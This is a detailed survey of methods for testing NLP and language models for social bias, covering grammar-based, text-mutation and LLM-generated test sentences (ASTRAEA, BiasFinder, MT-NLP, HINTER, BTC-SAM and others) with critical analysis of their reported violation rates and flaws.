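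In the example, "lawyer" is unusual only without the factor. If the software follows the published formula, it will flag some words by chance. Extreme cases are unusual with or without the factor. For example, the index for "CEO" in NeuralCoref was 6.5 and would still be 4.4 with the factor applied.

The index also compares words only with each other, so a system that failed equally often on every job would have no flagged words, however high its error rate. Because the rule covers values below −2, a word can be flagged for having unusually few violations.

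### Results on 18 systems

Soremekun and colleagues tested 18 systems in February 2021 or earlier. Eleven were sentiment analysis systems, including Google's service and five models the researchers trained themselves.

| Task | Systems | Test cases | Violations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 11 | 366,898 | 42,667 | 12% |
| Coreference resolution | 3 | 68,740 | 20,664 | 30% |
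| Filling in a missing word | 4 | 137,562 | 39,205 | 28% |
| Total | 18 | 573,200 | 102,536 | 18% |

The overall rate of 18% depends heavily on how the researchers ran the tests. It combines 13% in the random phase with 23% in the phase designed to find failures. For the missing-word task, it also combines six versions of the same test with different tolerances. At a tolerance of 0.05, 56% of the pairs were violations, compared with 12% at 0.30.

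For sentiment analysis, swapping words that indicate gender or race produced violations in 9% to 11% of test cases. The rate was 18% for neutral sentences such as "I saw Tia in the market". One system rated that sentence negative but rated it neutral when "Mark" replaced "Tia". In the random phase alone, the rates were 6% to 7% for the gender and race swaps and 14% for neutral sentences.

The likely reason is that neutral sentences contain no emotion word. A word like "disappointed" pushes the score far into the negative range, so a small shift caused by the name does not change the label. Without such a word, the score may be near the boundary between neutral and negative, where the same shift would change the label. If so, the systems were not necessarily more prejudiced on neutral sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who compared scores instead of labels, found only slightly larger gaps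 on their neutral templates.

The neutral sentences also make it unclear how much of the 9% to 11% came from gender and race. Soremekun and colleagues list no sensitive attribute for these sentences, but in their example the new name suggests a different race and gender. Changing a name can also change the label by itself, as CheckList's name swaps had shown. ASTRAEA's evaluation does not measure how often the label changes when both names come from the same group.

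The tool generated many test cases from the sentiment grammar, which has 48 rules and 237 terminals, but left most swaps untried. The random phase used 98.7% of the terminals at least once but only 16.1% of the possible pairs of sensitive words. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of words, since 10 names make 45 pairs and 40 names make 780. The tool could therefore miss a pair that a system mishandles. The second phase covered less, with 88.5% of terminals and 13.4% of pairs. On the smaller grammars for the other two tasks, the random phase covered at least 94% of the pairs.

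A grammar also cannot reveal a bias if its rules lack the relevant words. These words are easy to add, but the system being tested must be able to process them. When Soremekun and colleagues tried the singular "they", the three coreference systems gave no output for more than 90% of the sentences, so the evaluation compares only men and women.

### Comparisons with CheckList and MT-NLP

Soremekun and colleagues tested the same six sentiment systems with sentences from ASTRAEA and from CheckList, the template tool. The table shows the share of test cases that were violations.

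| System | ASTRAEA | CheckList |
|---|---|---|
| Vader | 11% | 4% |
| Vader, in the NLTK library | 10% | 4% |
| Stanford CoreNLP | 8% | 5% |
| Google's service | 12% | 11% |
| TextBlob, pattern analysis | 8% | 23% |
| TextBlob, naive Bayes | 8% | 23% |

ASTRAEA had the higher rate on four of the six systems, but this is weak evidence that grammars work better than templates. Averaged over all six, CheckList's rate was higher, at about 12% to ASTRAEA's 9.5%. The two found almost the same total number of violations, 8,750 for ASTRAEA and 8,576 for CheckList. The six results are also not fully independent, because the systems include two versions each of Vader and TextBlob, and CheckList found the same number of violations in both versions of each.

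For Google's service, ASTRAEA's 12% comes from its second phase, which favors words that appeared in earlier failures. Its random phase had a rate of 10.7%, about the same as CheckList's. ASTRAEA's small advantage over CheckList on that system therefore came from the search, not from the grammar's sentences, and a template tool could use the same kind of search. Soremekun and colleagues describe the two tools as complementary, which fits the results better than ranking them would.

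The difference from MT-NLP, an earlier tool that edits existing text, is much larger. On Google's service, MT-NLP found 140 violations in 30,504 test cases (0.5%), while ASTRAEA found 2,172 in 17,713 (12.3%). Soremekun and colleagues took the MT-NLP figures from the MT-NLP paper, so the two tools ran on different sentences, and Google may have changed its service between the tests. The comparison shows that ASTRAEA's short sentences produced violations far more often, but not that they revealed more of the bias that users would encounter.

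### Retraining on the failures

ASTRAEA can also generate training data to correct the problems it finds. It writes new sentences that contain the words with high error rates, labels them and adds them to the data for retraining. It can label the sentences automatically because the grammar keeps positive and negative words in separate rules, so a sentence with "excited", for example, is labeled positive. This works only if the grammar is simple. If it could also generate "not excited", the label would be wrong.

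Soremekun and colleagues retrained a sentiment classifier with new sentences equal to 1% to 5% of its original training data. Violations fell by 43% with the smallest addition, 93% with the largest, and 76% on average. Accuracy on the original task fell from 87% to an average of 85.6%.

The 76% figure comes from sentences that the same grammar generated, so the model may simply have learned the grammar's style. For a harder test, the researchers used Winogender, a set of hand-written sentences about people in different occupations. They inserted the words that had caused the most violations and compared the model before and after retraining.

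The paper gives two results for this test because the experiment changed between versions. In February 2021, Soremekun and colleagues reported an average reduction of 45% across five retrained models, but the results were erratic, with 19% for one model and 76% for another. For the version published in 2022, they trained 130 models, ten for each of 13 amounts of new data, to lessen the effect of chance in any single training run. The average reduction was 51%, although the paper's list of contributions still gives 45%.

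About half of the violations therefore remained when the sentences did not come from the grammar. With the five worst words, the average error rate fell from 14.4% to 6.9%. The sentence structures were new to the model, but the retraining had targeted the words, which made the test easier. The test does not measure whether retraining on "CEO" also helps with a job title that the grammar does not contain.

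### A "stricter" rule for groups

The tests so far concern individual fairness, but ASTRAEA also tests group fairness in systems that fill in a missing word. It treats each of 43 occupations as a group and generates about 150 sentences for each, such as "The salesperson took a taxi to … home". For each occupation, it separately averages the system's confidence in "his" and in "her". An occupation counts as a violation if its average has an anomaly index above 2 or below −2. In one reported result, receptionists had an index of −3.61 for "his" and 5.66 for "her". Across four versions of BERT, about 9% of occupations were violations for "his" and 10% for "her".

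Soremekun and colleagues call this rule stricter than the usual demand for equal rates. In their proof, they argue that any violation of their rule also violates equal rates, while a very small difference between groups violates only equal rates. Their rule is therefore more lenient, and a system can pass it and still treat groups unequally.

The rule can allow large differences. Suppose a system's average confidence in "his" is 10% for nurses, 30% for cleaners, 50% for teachers, 70% for lawyers and 90% for CEOs. The median is 50% and the MAD is 20 percentage points, so the indices are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. None is beyond the cut-off, so the system passes despite a gap of 80 points between nurses and CEOs. The rule misses this gap because it detects occupations that are far from the rest, and here the whole range is wide.

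The number of violations is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the software scales the MAD. If the averages followed a normal distribution, the published formula would flag about 8 of the 43 occupations, and the scaled version about 2. The four models averaged a little over 4. Which occupations were flagged is better evidence of bias than how many. For BERT, they included receptionists, nurses and hairdressers, and for all three its confidence was unusually low in "his" and high in "her".

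Both rules compare one occupation with another, so a system that preferred "his" equally strongly for every job would satisfy both. A tester who considers that unfair needs a different standard, and Soremekun and colleagues mention two, an equal chance of each pronoun or a match with the actual workforce. In the US labor statistics they cite, about 44% of doctors were women. For the doctor flying home, BERT's confidence in "her" was only 17.9%, far from either standard.

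### Combining several attributes

ASTRAEA usually changes one sensitive word at a time, but some biases may appear only when attributes combine. For example, a chatbot might suggest a wide range of careers to men and to young women but fewer to older women. Researchers call this intersectional bias. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) presents a tool that tests for it by putting several attributes into each sentence.

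GenFair starts with 15 templates that have blanks for attributes such as religion, occupation and income. After filling them to make 3,000 sentences, it produces variations using three methods from software testing:

- Equivalence partitioning divides the values of an attribute into classes, such as young, middle-aged and elderly, and uses examples from each.
- Mutation operators strengthen, weaken, negate or replace an attribute. "Financial hardship" may become "severe financial hardship".
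- Boundary value analysis moves an attribute to an extreme, for instance from no children to many.

The result was 37,000 sentences, of which Srinivasan and Abdel used the first 7,000. To test a language model, GenFair changes the attributes in a sentence again and gives the model both versions. A classifier then labels the tone of each answer, for example as happy, sad or angry. GenFair counts the pair as a violation if the two tones break the expected relation, which is normally that they match.

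Srinivasan and Abdel compared GenFair with plain templates and with an ASTRAEA-style grammar. The results below are for GPT-4.0 and LLaMA 3.0, both from before 2025.

| Measure | GenFair | Templates | ASTRAEA-style grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, GPT-4.0 | 73% | 54% | 39% |
| Violations, LLaMA 3.0 | 69% | 51% | 36% |
| Variety of structure (higher is more varied) | 10.06 | 9.56 | 5.31 |
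| Variety of meaning (higher is more varied) | 76.68 | 60.73 | 24.81 |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 291 | 116 | 6,722 |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so awkward or ungrammatical sentences tend to score high. The grammar's score of 6,722 indicates a problem with this baseline. The grammar's sentences all follow one frame, in which a person "who is an" occupation "from an" economic condition feels or seems happy, sad or similar. Filled in literally, the frame gives sentences such as "The Asian liberal, who is an engineer from an unemployed, feels happy." The original ASTRAEA, by contrast, had 48 rules for sentiment analysis alone. The comparison shows that one clumsy frame performs poorly, but it is weak evidence about grammars in general.

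GenFair's violation rates probably overstate bias, because some of its changes ought to affect the answer. In one worked example, the tool changes a female beginner engineer into a male senior engineer, and both ask for career advice. A good adviser would answer them differently regardless of gender. In another example, a nurse who "is recognized" for excellent care becomes one who "is not recognized", and a less cheerful answer to the second sentence would be reasonable.

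Some violations may also have been due to chance. Srinivasan and Abdel give the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, as 0.7 in one part of the paper and 0 in another. At 0.7, a model could answer the same question in different tones, and the researchers collected only one answer per sentence.

The results also do not show whether the models had intersectional biases. In the career advice example, a tester would have to compare younger and older men as well as younger and older women. If advice became narrower with age for both men and women, the cause could be age alone. Srinivasan and Abdel report violation rates for each type of change, but do not separate the effect of a combination of attributes from the effects of the individual attributes.

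## Sentences made by changing words in existing text

Film reviews and social media posts have a variety that templates and grammars lack, because people ramble, joke, misspell words and mention the same person several times. A tester can use that variety by replacing the words that mark a social group in a real text, which produces an edited text called a mutant.

Making a mutant is harder than filling in a template. When "Jake" becomes "Julia", his pronouns must change too, but the software can't change every "he" to "she", because the review may also mention other men. It has to work out which words refer to Jake and change all of them. Some pronouns also have two counterparts. "Her" becomes "his" in "she plays her part" but "him" in "I liked her".

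### How BiasFinder edits a review

BiasFinder, the tool by Asyrofi and colleagues, turns each suitable text into a template. One of their examples is a review of the film *Never Been Kissed*, which includes the words "Drew Barrymore is excellent again, she plays her part well". The tool handles it in six steps:

1. Find the names. A program for named entity recognition, which picks out names of people, places and organizations, marks "Drew Barrymore" as a person.
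2. Link the mentions. Coreference software groups "Drew Barrymore", "she" and "her".
3. Filter the texts. The tool keeps a text only if exactly one group of mentions refers to a person. Every mention in the group must be a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase built on a gendered noun, such as "that guy".
4. Replace the mentions with blanks. The sentence becomes "{name} is excellent again, {he/she} plays {his/her} part well". Each pronoun blank has a grammatical role, so the tool knows whether to use "his" or "him".
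5. Fill the blanks consistently. One version has "James", "he" and "his", and another has "Anne", "she" and "her". By default, the tool uses 30 men's and 30 women's names that are common in the United States.
6. Compare the predictions. If a male and a female version get different labels, the pair is a fairness violation.

The tool compares the mutants with each other, not with the original review. If the label changed when "Anne" replaced Drew Barrymore's name, the cause might be that the review no longer mentioned a star. "James" and "Anne" both lack her fame, so comparing them is fairer.

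The filter guards against mistakes by coreference software. If the software failed to connect "she" with "Drew Barrymore", the tool might change the name and leave the pronoun. Rejecting every text that seems to mention more than one person prevents many of these errors, but it also excludes most texts. When Yang, Asyrofi and Lo (2021), in *BiasRV*, applied the same method to 25,000 film reviews, it could make mutants from only 3,042 (12%). They write that the other reviews had no words to change. That seems unlikely, since another tool found nouns for people in 17,165 of 20,000 reviews from the same collection. The filter probably rejected many reviews that mention several people, so the results may not apply to a review that compares two actors.

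The filter could also treat texts about men and women differently. BiasFinder uses NeuralCoref to link mentions of the same person, and this program often failed to connect "She" with a CEO in the tests of ASTRAEA. If NeuralCoref misses similar links in reviews, BiasFinder will lose more texts about women than about men.

### Occupations and countries

The occupation version of BiasFinder replaces the first job it finds in a text with each of 79 others. It chooses "a" or "an" to match and avoids criminal occupations and gendered titles. A new job title requires no new pronouns, so this version doesn't need the one-person filter. As a result, it made 14,319 templates from film reviews, compared with 3,015 for the gender version. In one review that begins "Great underrated movie", replacing "housekeeper" with "programmer" changed a system's label.

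This version also deletes any description in front of the job, so that "race car driver" does not become "race car secretary". But a review that mentions "a terrible driver" would also lose the word "terrible", which may be the strongest opinion in the sentence. Both mutants lose it, so the comparison is still fair, but the system is no longer processing what the reviewer wrote.

The country version changes only the name. It uses the pronouns in the text to identify the person's gender, then inserts names of the same gender from different countries. One review about a musician in Germany got different labels with the Somali name "Waabberi" and the Iranian name "Keyghobad". The tool has only one man's and one woman's name for each of 26 countries, so a system's apparent bias against a country could come from one unfamiliar name.

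### Gender results on five models

In their 2021 study, Asyrofi and colleagues tested five language models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, Muppet-RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They trained each model once on IMDB film reviews and once on tweets, which gave ten sentiment systems. They compared BiasFinder with the Equity Evaluation Corpus and with MT-NLP, the earlier editing tool. The table gives total gender violations across the five models.

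| Test sentences | Models trained on film reviews | Models trained on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BiasFinder | 42,349 | 124,417 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 22,942 | 2,110 |
| MT-NLP | 4,530 | 4,028 |

BiasFinder found the most violations in all ten systems. But these totals are poor evidence that its sentences reveal more bias, because pairing 30 men's names with 30 women's names can produce up to 900 pairs from a single review.

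The choice of test sentences can reverse the ranking of individual models, so a developer who wants the least biased model might choose differently depending on the test. Among the models trained on film reviews, ALBERT had the most violations on BiasFinder's mutants (14,966) but the fewest on the Equity Evaluation Corpus (2,678). Training data also affected the ranking. On BiasFinder's mutants, Muppet-RoBERTa had the fewest violations of the five models when trained on film reviews (5,747) and the most when trained on tweets (51,569).

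### Changing one word at a time

*Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) presents MT-NLP, a tool designed to work without a fixed list of swaps. It looks up each noun in ConceptNet, a database that connects words by relations such as "is a". If the noun is within two links of "human" or a similar word, the tool treats it as a word for a person. "Policewoman", for example, is two links from "human".

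The tool can then replace the noun with its counterpart for another group, which Ma and colleagues call analogy mutation. It uses word embeddings, in which pairs of words with similar relations tend to be a similar distance apart. If W(x) is the embedding of the word x, then

W(actor) − W(male) + W(female) ≈ W(actress).

The tool calculates the left side and converts the result back into a word. The same arithmetic can turn "church" into "mosque" if the tester chooses religion instead of gender. If a noun is neutral, the tool can instead add an adjective, as when "soldiers" becomes "male soldiers". It then discards sentences that score badly on a measure of fluency.

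The 17,165 usable reviews produced 174,183 mutants, 82% of them by adding an adjective. Each of the five systems, including Google's service, changed its label for only 0.4% to 0.8% of the mutants it processed. In 2020, Amazon's service did so for 197 of 28,425 mutants and Microsoft's for 104 of 28,721. Two simple models that Ma and colleagues had trained themselves processed all 174,183 mutants and changed their labels for 1,111 and 1,322.

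MT-NLP does not track which words refer to the same person. This causes no trouble when it changes "his uncle" to "his aunt", because "his" refers to someone other than the uncle. But it would change "The actor forgot his lines" to "The actress forgot his lines", which seems to be about another person's lines. Such errors may be one reason raters found MT-NLP's mutants less fluent than BiasFinder's.

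Adding an adjective creates a different problem. One violation came from changing "Union soldiers" to "Union male soldiers". The original doesn't mention gender, so the pair doesn't compare men with women. The new phrase is also odd, and that alone might have changed the label.

### Changing two attributes at once

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that edits existing texts to look for intersectional bias. The researchers extracted its dictionary of words for race, gender and body from a collection of annotated social media posts. When a text contains words from two of these categories, the tool makes three altered versions, two with a single change each and one with both changes. If the output changes only when both words are changed, the researchers call the bias hidden, because a tester who changed one attribute at a time would miss it.

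In one film review, the tool changed "people" to "trans women" and "British moviegoers" to "Pakistani moviegoers". GPT-3.5 rated the review negative after either change alone, but positive after both.

HINTER compares the grammar of each mutant with that of the original, including each word's part of speech and its relation to other words. It discards a mutant if the patterns differ, but allows some extra words, so that "man" can become "disabled man". For example, it rejects a mutant in which a possessive "his" has become "him". It does not link mentions of the same person either, so it would accept "The actress forgot his lines", which has the same grammar as the original.

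The check discarded 97.58% of about 132 million mutants. Long texts fail more often because every sentence has to pass, and four of the five datasets consist of legal texts. Souani and colleagues count every changed output from a discarded mutant as a false alarm, which assumes that the check is always right. By that count, 91% of the apparent violations in 16 of the models would have been false alarms without the check. But in a sample of the legal texts, the writing tool Grammarly gave discarded mutants an average score of 73.4%, compared with 78.4% for the originals. The gap is small, so many of the discarded mutants may have been usable.

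Across 18 models, 14.61% of the double changes that passed the check altered the output, and 16.62% of these violations were hidden. The overall figure combines very different tasks. On film reviews, which the researchers used to test GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both from before 2025, the rate was 5.43%. On European Union laws, for which a model must choose several topics from a list of 100, GPT-3.5's answer changed in 91% of cases. GPT-3.5 was also inaccurate on that task, so much of the change may have come from general instability.

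On film reviews, 28% of the violations were hidden. Hidden violations can occur without a special bias against people with both attributes. Suppose a system scores a review 0.55 and labels anything above 0.50 positive. If changing the race word lowers the score by 0.03, and changing the gender word also lowers it by 0.03, either change alone leaves the review positive. Together they lower the score to 0.49, and the label becomes negative. The violation is hidden because only the combination changes the label, even though each change lowers the score by the same amount as it does alone.

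### Edits that change the meaning

Sometimes the software finds the right word but the replacement doesn't fit. One review mentions an actor who plays "Alex's grandfather and driver of the tour car". BiasFinder replaced "driver" with "secretary", which produced "secretary of the tour car". It deletes descriptive words before a job title, as in "race car driver", but not after it. Raters found the occupation mutants the least fluent of BiasFinder's three kinds.

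Replacing gendered nouns can cause a similar problem. BiasFinder turns "That guy from 'Blade Runner'" into a template with a blank for "guy". Its list of replacements includes "father", "sister", "boy" and "girl". If it fills the blank with every noun on the list, some pairs of sentences will differ in age or family role as well as gender.

A mutant may also change the opinion itself. In a review that calls the film *The Aristocats* "so funny and cute", HINTER replaced "cute" with "manly" as a change of body type, even though the word describes a film. The new version no longer gives the same praise. The mutant passed the grammar check because both words are adjectives, and Souani and colleagues present the resulting label change as an example of hidden bias.

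Even a fluent mutant can contain facts about the original person. After the edit, "James" stars in *Never Been Kissed*, a film that many language models were trained on text about. The claim that "Pakistani moviegoers" will recognize someone from Cannon and Ball, a British comedy duo, is much less plausible than the original. These leftover facts can favor one side of a pair, since a male mutant fits the rest of the text better than a female one if the original person was a man.

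Yang and colleagues took a review of a horror film by the singer Dee Snider and replaced his name with each of 30 men's names and 30 women's names. A BERT model rated the review positive with every man's name and negative with every woman's name, so the difference cannot be due to one unusual name. But the result is still hard to interpret, because the review mentions Snider's band, Twisted Sister, and a film that "he" wrote and directed. Yang and colleagues describe changing only the name. If "he" stayed in the text, the versions with women's names also had a mismatched pronoun, which could have affected the label.

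### Checking predictions while a system is running

Tools that edit existing text can also check the texts that users send to a working system. BiasRV, by Yang and colleagues, uses BiasFinder to make up to 30 male and 30 female mutants of each incoming text. It raises an alarm unless

|pos_F − pos_M| ≤ α,

where pos_F and pos_M are the shares of female and male mutants that the system labels positive. The default for α is 0.10. Shares of 70% and 71% would pass, while 70% and 50% would trigger an alarm.

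Checking every mutant is slow, so BiasRV first tries at most four of each gender. If all of them get the same label, it stops. In a 2021 test on a BERT model, this shortcut reduced the time spent analyzing mutants by 74% and missed 6.7% of the biased predictions. But BiasRV flagged only 15 of the 3,042 reviews it could check, so that miss rate depends on very few cases.

The shortcut works best when the bias is extreme. If all the men's versions were positive and all the women's negative, any sample would reveal the difference. Now suppose that all 30 men's versions and 24 of the 30 women's versions were positive. The gap of 20 percentage points should trigger an alarm, but the chance of picking four positive women's versions is

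(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ≈ 39%.

The shortcut also doesn't reduce the time needed to make the mutants, which was as much as eight seconds for a long review.

Mutants can also help correct a prediction. A company that buys sentiment analysis from another firm usually can't retrain the model, but it can change how it uses the results. In *BiasHeal*, Yang, Jain and colleagues propose a method for this situation that applies rules to the system's predictions on the mutants. One simple rule is to use the label that most of the mutants receive. Asyrofi and colleagues report that the method corrected unfair results without reducing accuracy.

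Ma and colleagues instead combine the scores of a text and its mutants in a weighted average. Their method guarantees that, for any two texts x and x′ in a group consisting of one original and k mutants, the adjusted scores satisfy

f(x) ≤ e^ε × f(x′).

The tester chooses ε. At ε = 0, all the texts in the group get the same score. For example, if a system scored a review 0.4 with "uncle" and 0.7 with "aunt", both would get 0.55. At ε = 0.1, the higher score can be at most about 10.5% above the lower one. Two such scores can still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for a positive label, so the guarantee doesn't rule out every violation. In the tests, setting ε to 0.1 removed more than 98% of violations on average.

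At ε = 10, the mutants have almost no influence on the adjusted score, yet the method still removed 99.3% of the violations in Google's service. Most of these violations occurred because one version of a text scored exactly zero, which counted as neutral, while the other counted as positive or negative. A tiny shift away from zero made the labels match, even though the scores were almost as far apart as before.

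The guarantee covers only the mutants that the tool generates, so it doesn't protect groups that the tool has no words for. The shared score can still be wrong. Providing the guarantee also takes more computation, because the system has to process an average of about ten mutants for every text.

Developers who control the model can add a similar guarantee during training. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021) reports that training models to withstand word substitutions also improved group fairness, including equalized odds. But industry has been slow to adopt either kind of method. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies on fairness in software of all kinds and found that the work was still largely academic, with little involvement from industry.

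## Test sentences written by language models

Tools that swap words in real texts change only the words on their lists. Such a tool may miss a comment that refers to Muslims only by mentioning headscarves, or it may replace "Muslims" with another group and leave in a mention of headscarves that no longer fits. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence, including these indirect references. It can also write new test sentences, or rewrite templates in the style of tweets or Wikipedia. However, the tester has less control over which words a language model changes.

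Researchers at first had to adapt language models to write test sentences. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a way to steer GPT-2, an early language model, to write altered texts that make other systems fail. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), researchers trained a rewriting model on 98,000 examples in which people had changed the demographic group mentioned in a text. Later researchers could give a general-purpose model written instructions instead.

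### Removing a group from a comment

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues took harmless internet comments that mention a group and had Google's LaMDA model rewrite them without mentioning it. Each rewrite had to stay harmless and keep as much of the meaning as possible. If a toxicity detector rated the original much more toxic than the rewrite, the mention of the group was the likely reason.

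The prompt contained seven examples of rewriting, such as making a sentence scarier, followed by the comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". Examples about the groups themselves worked no better, and the model copied from them. When the last example was about a transgender weightlifter from New Zealand, the rewrites of 100 comments contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand.

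Some of the rewrites would be hard to produce from a word list. The model changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed". A word list would probably replace "transgender" with "cisgender", but people rarely use that word except when discussing transgender people, so the sentence would still allude to them. In another comment, the model replaced a Jewish gun-rights group with the National Rifle Association, changing both the abbreviation and the full name.

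LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment. Software kept a version only if it scored above 0.5 on both BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. It also discarded any version in which a classifier still detected a mention of the group. Human raters then checked the best remaining version and counted it as good if it was fluent, did not refer to the group, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and was reasonably close to it in meaning. The table gives the results for 200 comments about Islam.

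| Method | Good versions |
|---|---|
| Swapping words from a list | 84.5% |
| LaMDA | 62.3% |
| Deleting words from a list | 33.0% |
| Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model | 10.5% |

Swapping words was therefore more reliable than the language model on this topic. On comments about Jewish, transgender and gay people, the two methods did about equally well, with 35% to 51% of versions rated good, although each word-swapping sample had only 20 comments. Some of LaMDA's failures came from how the software ranked its 16 attempts at each comment. Across all four topics, the top-ranked version failed for 200 comments, but for 105 of those, LaMDA had also written a usable version that the software ranked lower.

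Fryer and colleagues then ran the good versions of the Islam comments through Perspective, the toxicity service. The average score fell by 0.15 for LaMDA's versions and by 0.08 for those made by swapping words from a list. The researchers suggest that more varied rewrites may expose more of the classifier's bias. But the word list replaced Islam with Christianity, while LaMDA often removed religion altogether, so the two drops measure different things. The raters' standard also allowed some change of topic, which could lower the score by itself.

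### How BTC-SAM generates its tests

Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, present a tool that generates tests for sentiment analysis from very little input. The tester names a type of bias and the groups to compare, such as "race" with "Black" and "Asian". A language model then does the rest:

1. List stereotypes. For "she", the model's list included "nurturer", "teacher" and "homemaker".
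2. Write a sentence that combines a group with one of its stereotypes. For "Asian" and "engineer", the model wrote about an Asian engineer who won an award for research in robotics.
3. Rewrite the sentence for every other group, without changing anything else.
4. Write more sentences by changing the vocabulary, the grammar or the topic, and repeat step 3 for each of them.

Between 78% and 93% of the sentences from step 2 were positive. To balance them, the researchers told the model to reverse the sentiment in half of the versions with new vocabulary.

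Step 3 also works as a filter. If the model returns a sentence unchanged, as it should for a sentence about "the CEO" that gives no sign of gender, the software discards it. The researchers dropped 1,279 test cases (17.6%) because they were unnatural or did not give a valid comparison. Two of the researchers then read the rest and removed 635 more. The paper gives the total as 2,248, which is 334 more than the sum of these figures. It reports a discard rate of 37.9% for *BiasTestGPT* (2023), an earlier tool that has ChatGPT write sentences around terms the tester supplies.

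The new sentences are longer and more varied than those in the earlier sets, such as CrowS-Pairs, which consists of stereotypes that crowd workers wrote.

| Test set | Test cases | Different words | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 4,320 | 135 | 7.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,507 | 2,971 | 14.8 |
| BiasTestGPT | 8,382 | 4,077 | 17.9 |
| BTC-SAM with ChatGPT-3.5 | 5,898 | 5,693 | 22.1 |
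| BTC-SAM with Llama 3 8B | 2,808 | 4,220 | 25.4 |

The people who wrote CrowS-Pairs still used a more varied vocabulary than ChatGPT, relative to the size of the set. The ratio of distinct words to test cases is about two for CrowS-Pairs and about one for the ChatGPT set, though small sets tend to score higher on this measure because words repeat more as a set grows.

### Violations in 14 sentiment systems

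Kardkovács and colleagues ran the test sets on 14 popular sentiment systems. A test case failed if any two of its versions got different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. The table shows the average share of failed test cases, calculated from the results for each system, except for BTC-SAM's figure for race, which comes from the paper's summary.

| Bias | BTC-SAM | CrowS-Pairs | BiasTestGPT | Equity Evaluation Corpus |
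|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11.0% | 13.2% | 7.0% | – |
| Disability | 20.5% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Gender | 11.2% | 13.8% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Nationality | 14.4% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Race | 11.2% | 13.2% | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| Religion | 17.0% | 15.4% | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | 17.2% | 17.6% | – | – |

BTC-SAM found violations more often than BiasTestGPT on all three biases that both cover, but less often than CrowS-Pairs on five of seven. The summary gives lower averages for some of these rates, including 5.8% for gender with BTC-SAM, so small differences between the test sets mean little.

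Its higher rates for nationality and religion may come from the number of groups. A test case for nationality has five versions, which make ten pairs, and a difference in any pair counts as a failure, while a case in CrowS-Pairs has only one pair. Also, some of the 14 systems label emotions instead of sentiment, so a change from "joy" to "admiration" counts as a violation even though both are positive.

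### A rewrite that changes more than the group

One BTC-SAM sentence reads "The blind student expressed his creativity through tactile paintings during the visual arts classes". In another version, the student is autistic and the paintings are "vibrant". More than one sentiment system treated the two versions differently.

This is poor evidence of bias, because "vibrant" is praise and "tactile" is a neutral description. To separate the two changes, a tester needs two more sentences, each with only one of them. Suppose that a system gave the four sentences these invented scores:

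| | Tactile paintings | Vibrant paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Blind student | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Autistic student | 0.55 | 0.80 |

BTC-SAM would compare only the blind student's tactile paintings (0.55) with the autistic student's vibrant ones (0.80). It would count the 0.25 gap as a violation, although the disability does not affect the score. This comparison can also hide a bias. If the system scored every sentence about an autistic student 0.25 lower, both sentences would score 0.55 and the system would pass.

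Other rewrites change the event. In one test case, a Christian athlete trains for a basketball tournament, a Jewish athlete for the Maccabiah Games, and a Muslim athlete for a tournament in kabaddi, a South Asian sport.

Such changes are hard to prevent because they often make a sentence more natural. When LaMDA rewrote a comment about headscarves to be about yarmulkes, it also changed "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man", presumably because yarmulkes are mostly worn by men. The new comment makes sense, but the two comments now differ in gender as well as religion.

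*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* shows a trade-off between natural wording and control over the terms used. The researchers had a language model rewrite social media posts. When the model had to use a fixed list of group terms, it produced phrases such as "coming out as old". It also changed the Dutch idiom "to make someone black", which means to discredit someone, into the meaningless "to make someone white". When the model could choose its own terms, it kept to gender terms in "coming out as a woman", but it also replaced a football club's colors with terms for education. The researchers used these rewrites only as training data and went back to templates to measure fairness.

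### What the safeguards miss

Testers can tell the model to change as little as possible, but this doesn't always work. BTC-SAM's prompt for step 3 says not to change the meaning or other parts of the sentence, and the model still wrote "vibrant".

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found the same problem in newer models. They gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. In a bias probe, such edits could change the sentiment or remove the words that show a person's gender. One model, told to correct only the grammar, reversed a student's claim that the cars' advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. The models also had an expert's feedback on each essay, which invited bigger changes, so these figures probably overstate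 the problem for a single test sentence.

More detailed instructions can rule out particular errors. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that models asked to reverse a text's label sometimes returned it unchanged or just added a "not", which could make the text contradict itself. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) used a model to turn stereotypes into their opposites while keeping the group and the sentence structure. It also required affirmative sentences to stay affirmative, so that "are lazy" became "are hardworking" instead of "are not lazy".

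Automatic filters are better at catching rewrites that change too little or far too much than those with a single misleading word. The two sentences about paintings differ in only two words, so they would score above 0.6 on BLEU and pass the limit that Fryer and colleagues set. They would probably also pass the grammar check that Souani and colleagues use, because "tactile" and "vibrant" are both adjectives. A stricter limit on changed words would reject many valid rewrites, since a longer text may need several new pronouns. Classifiers that detect references to a group also make mistakes. Raters found that only 71% of the LaMDA rewrites that had passed the filters for the Islam comments were free of references to Islam.

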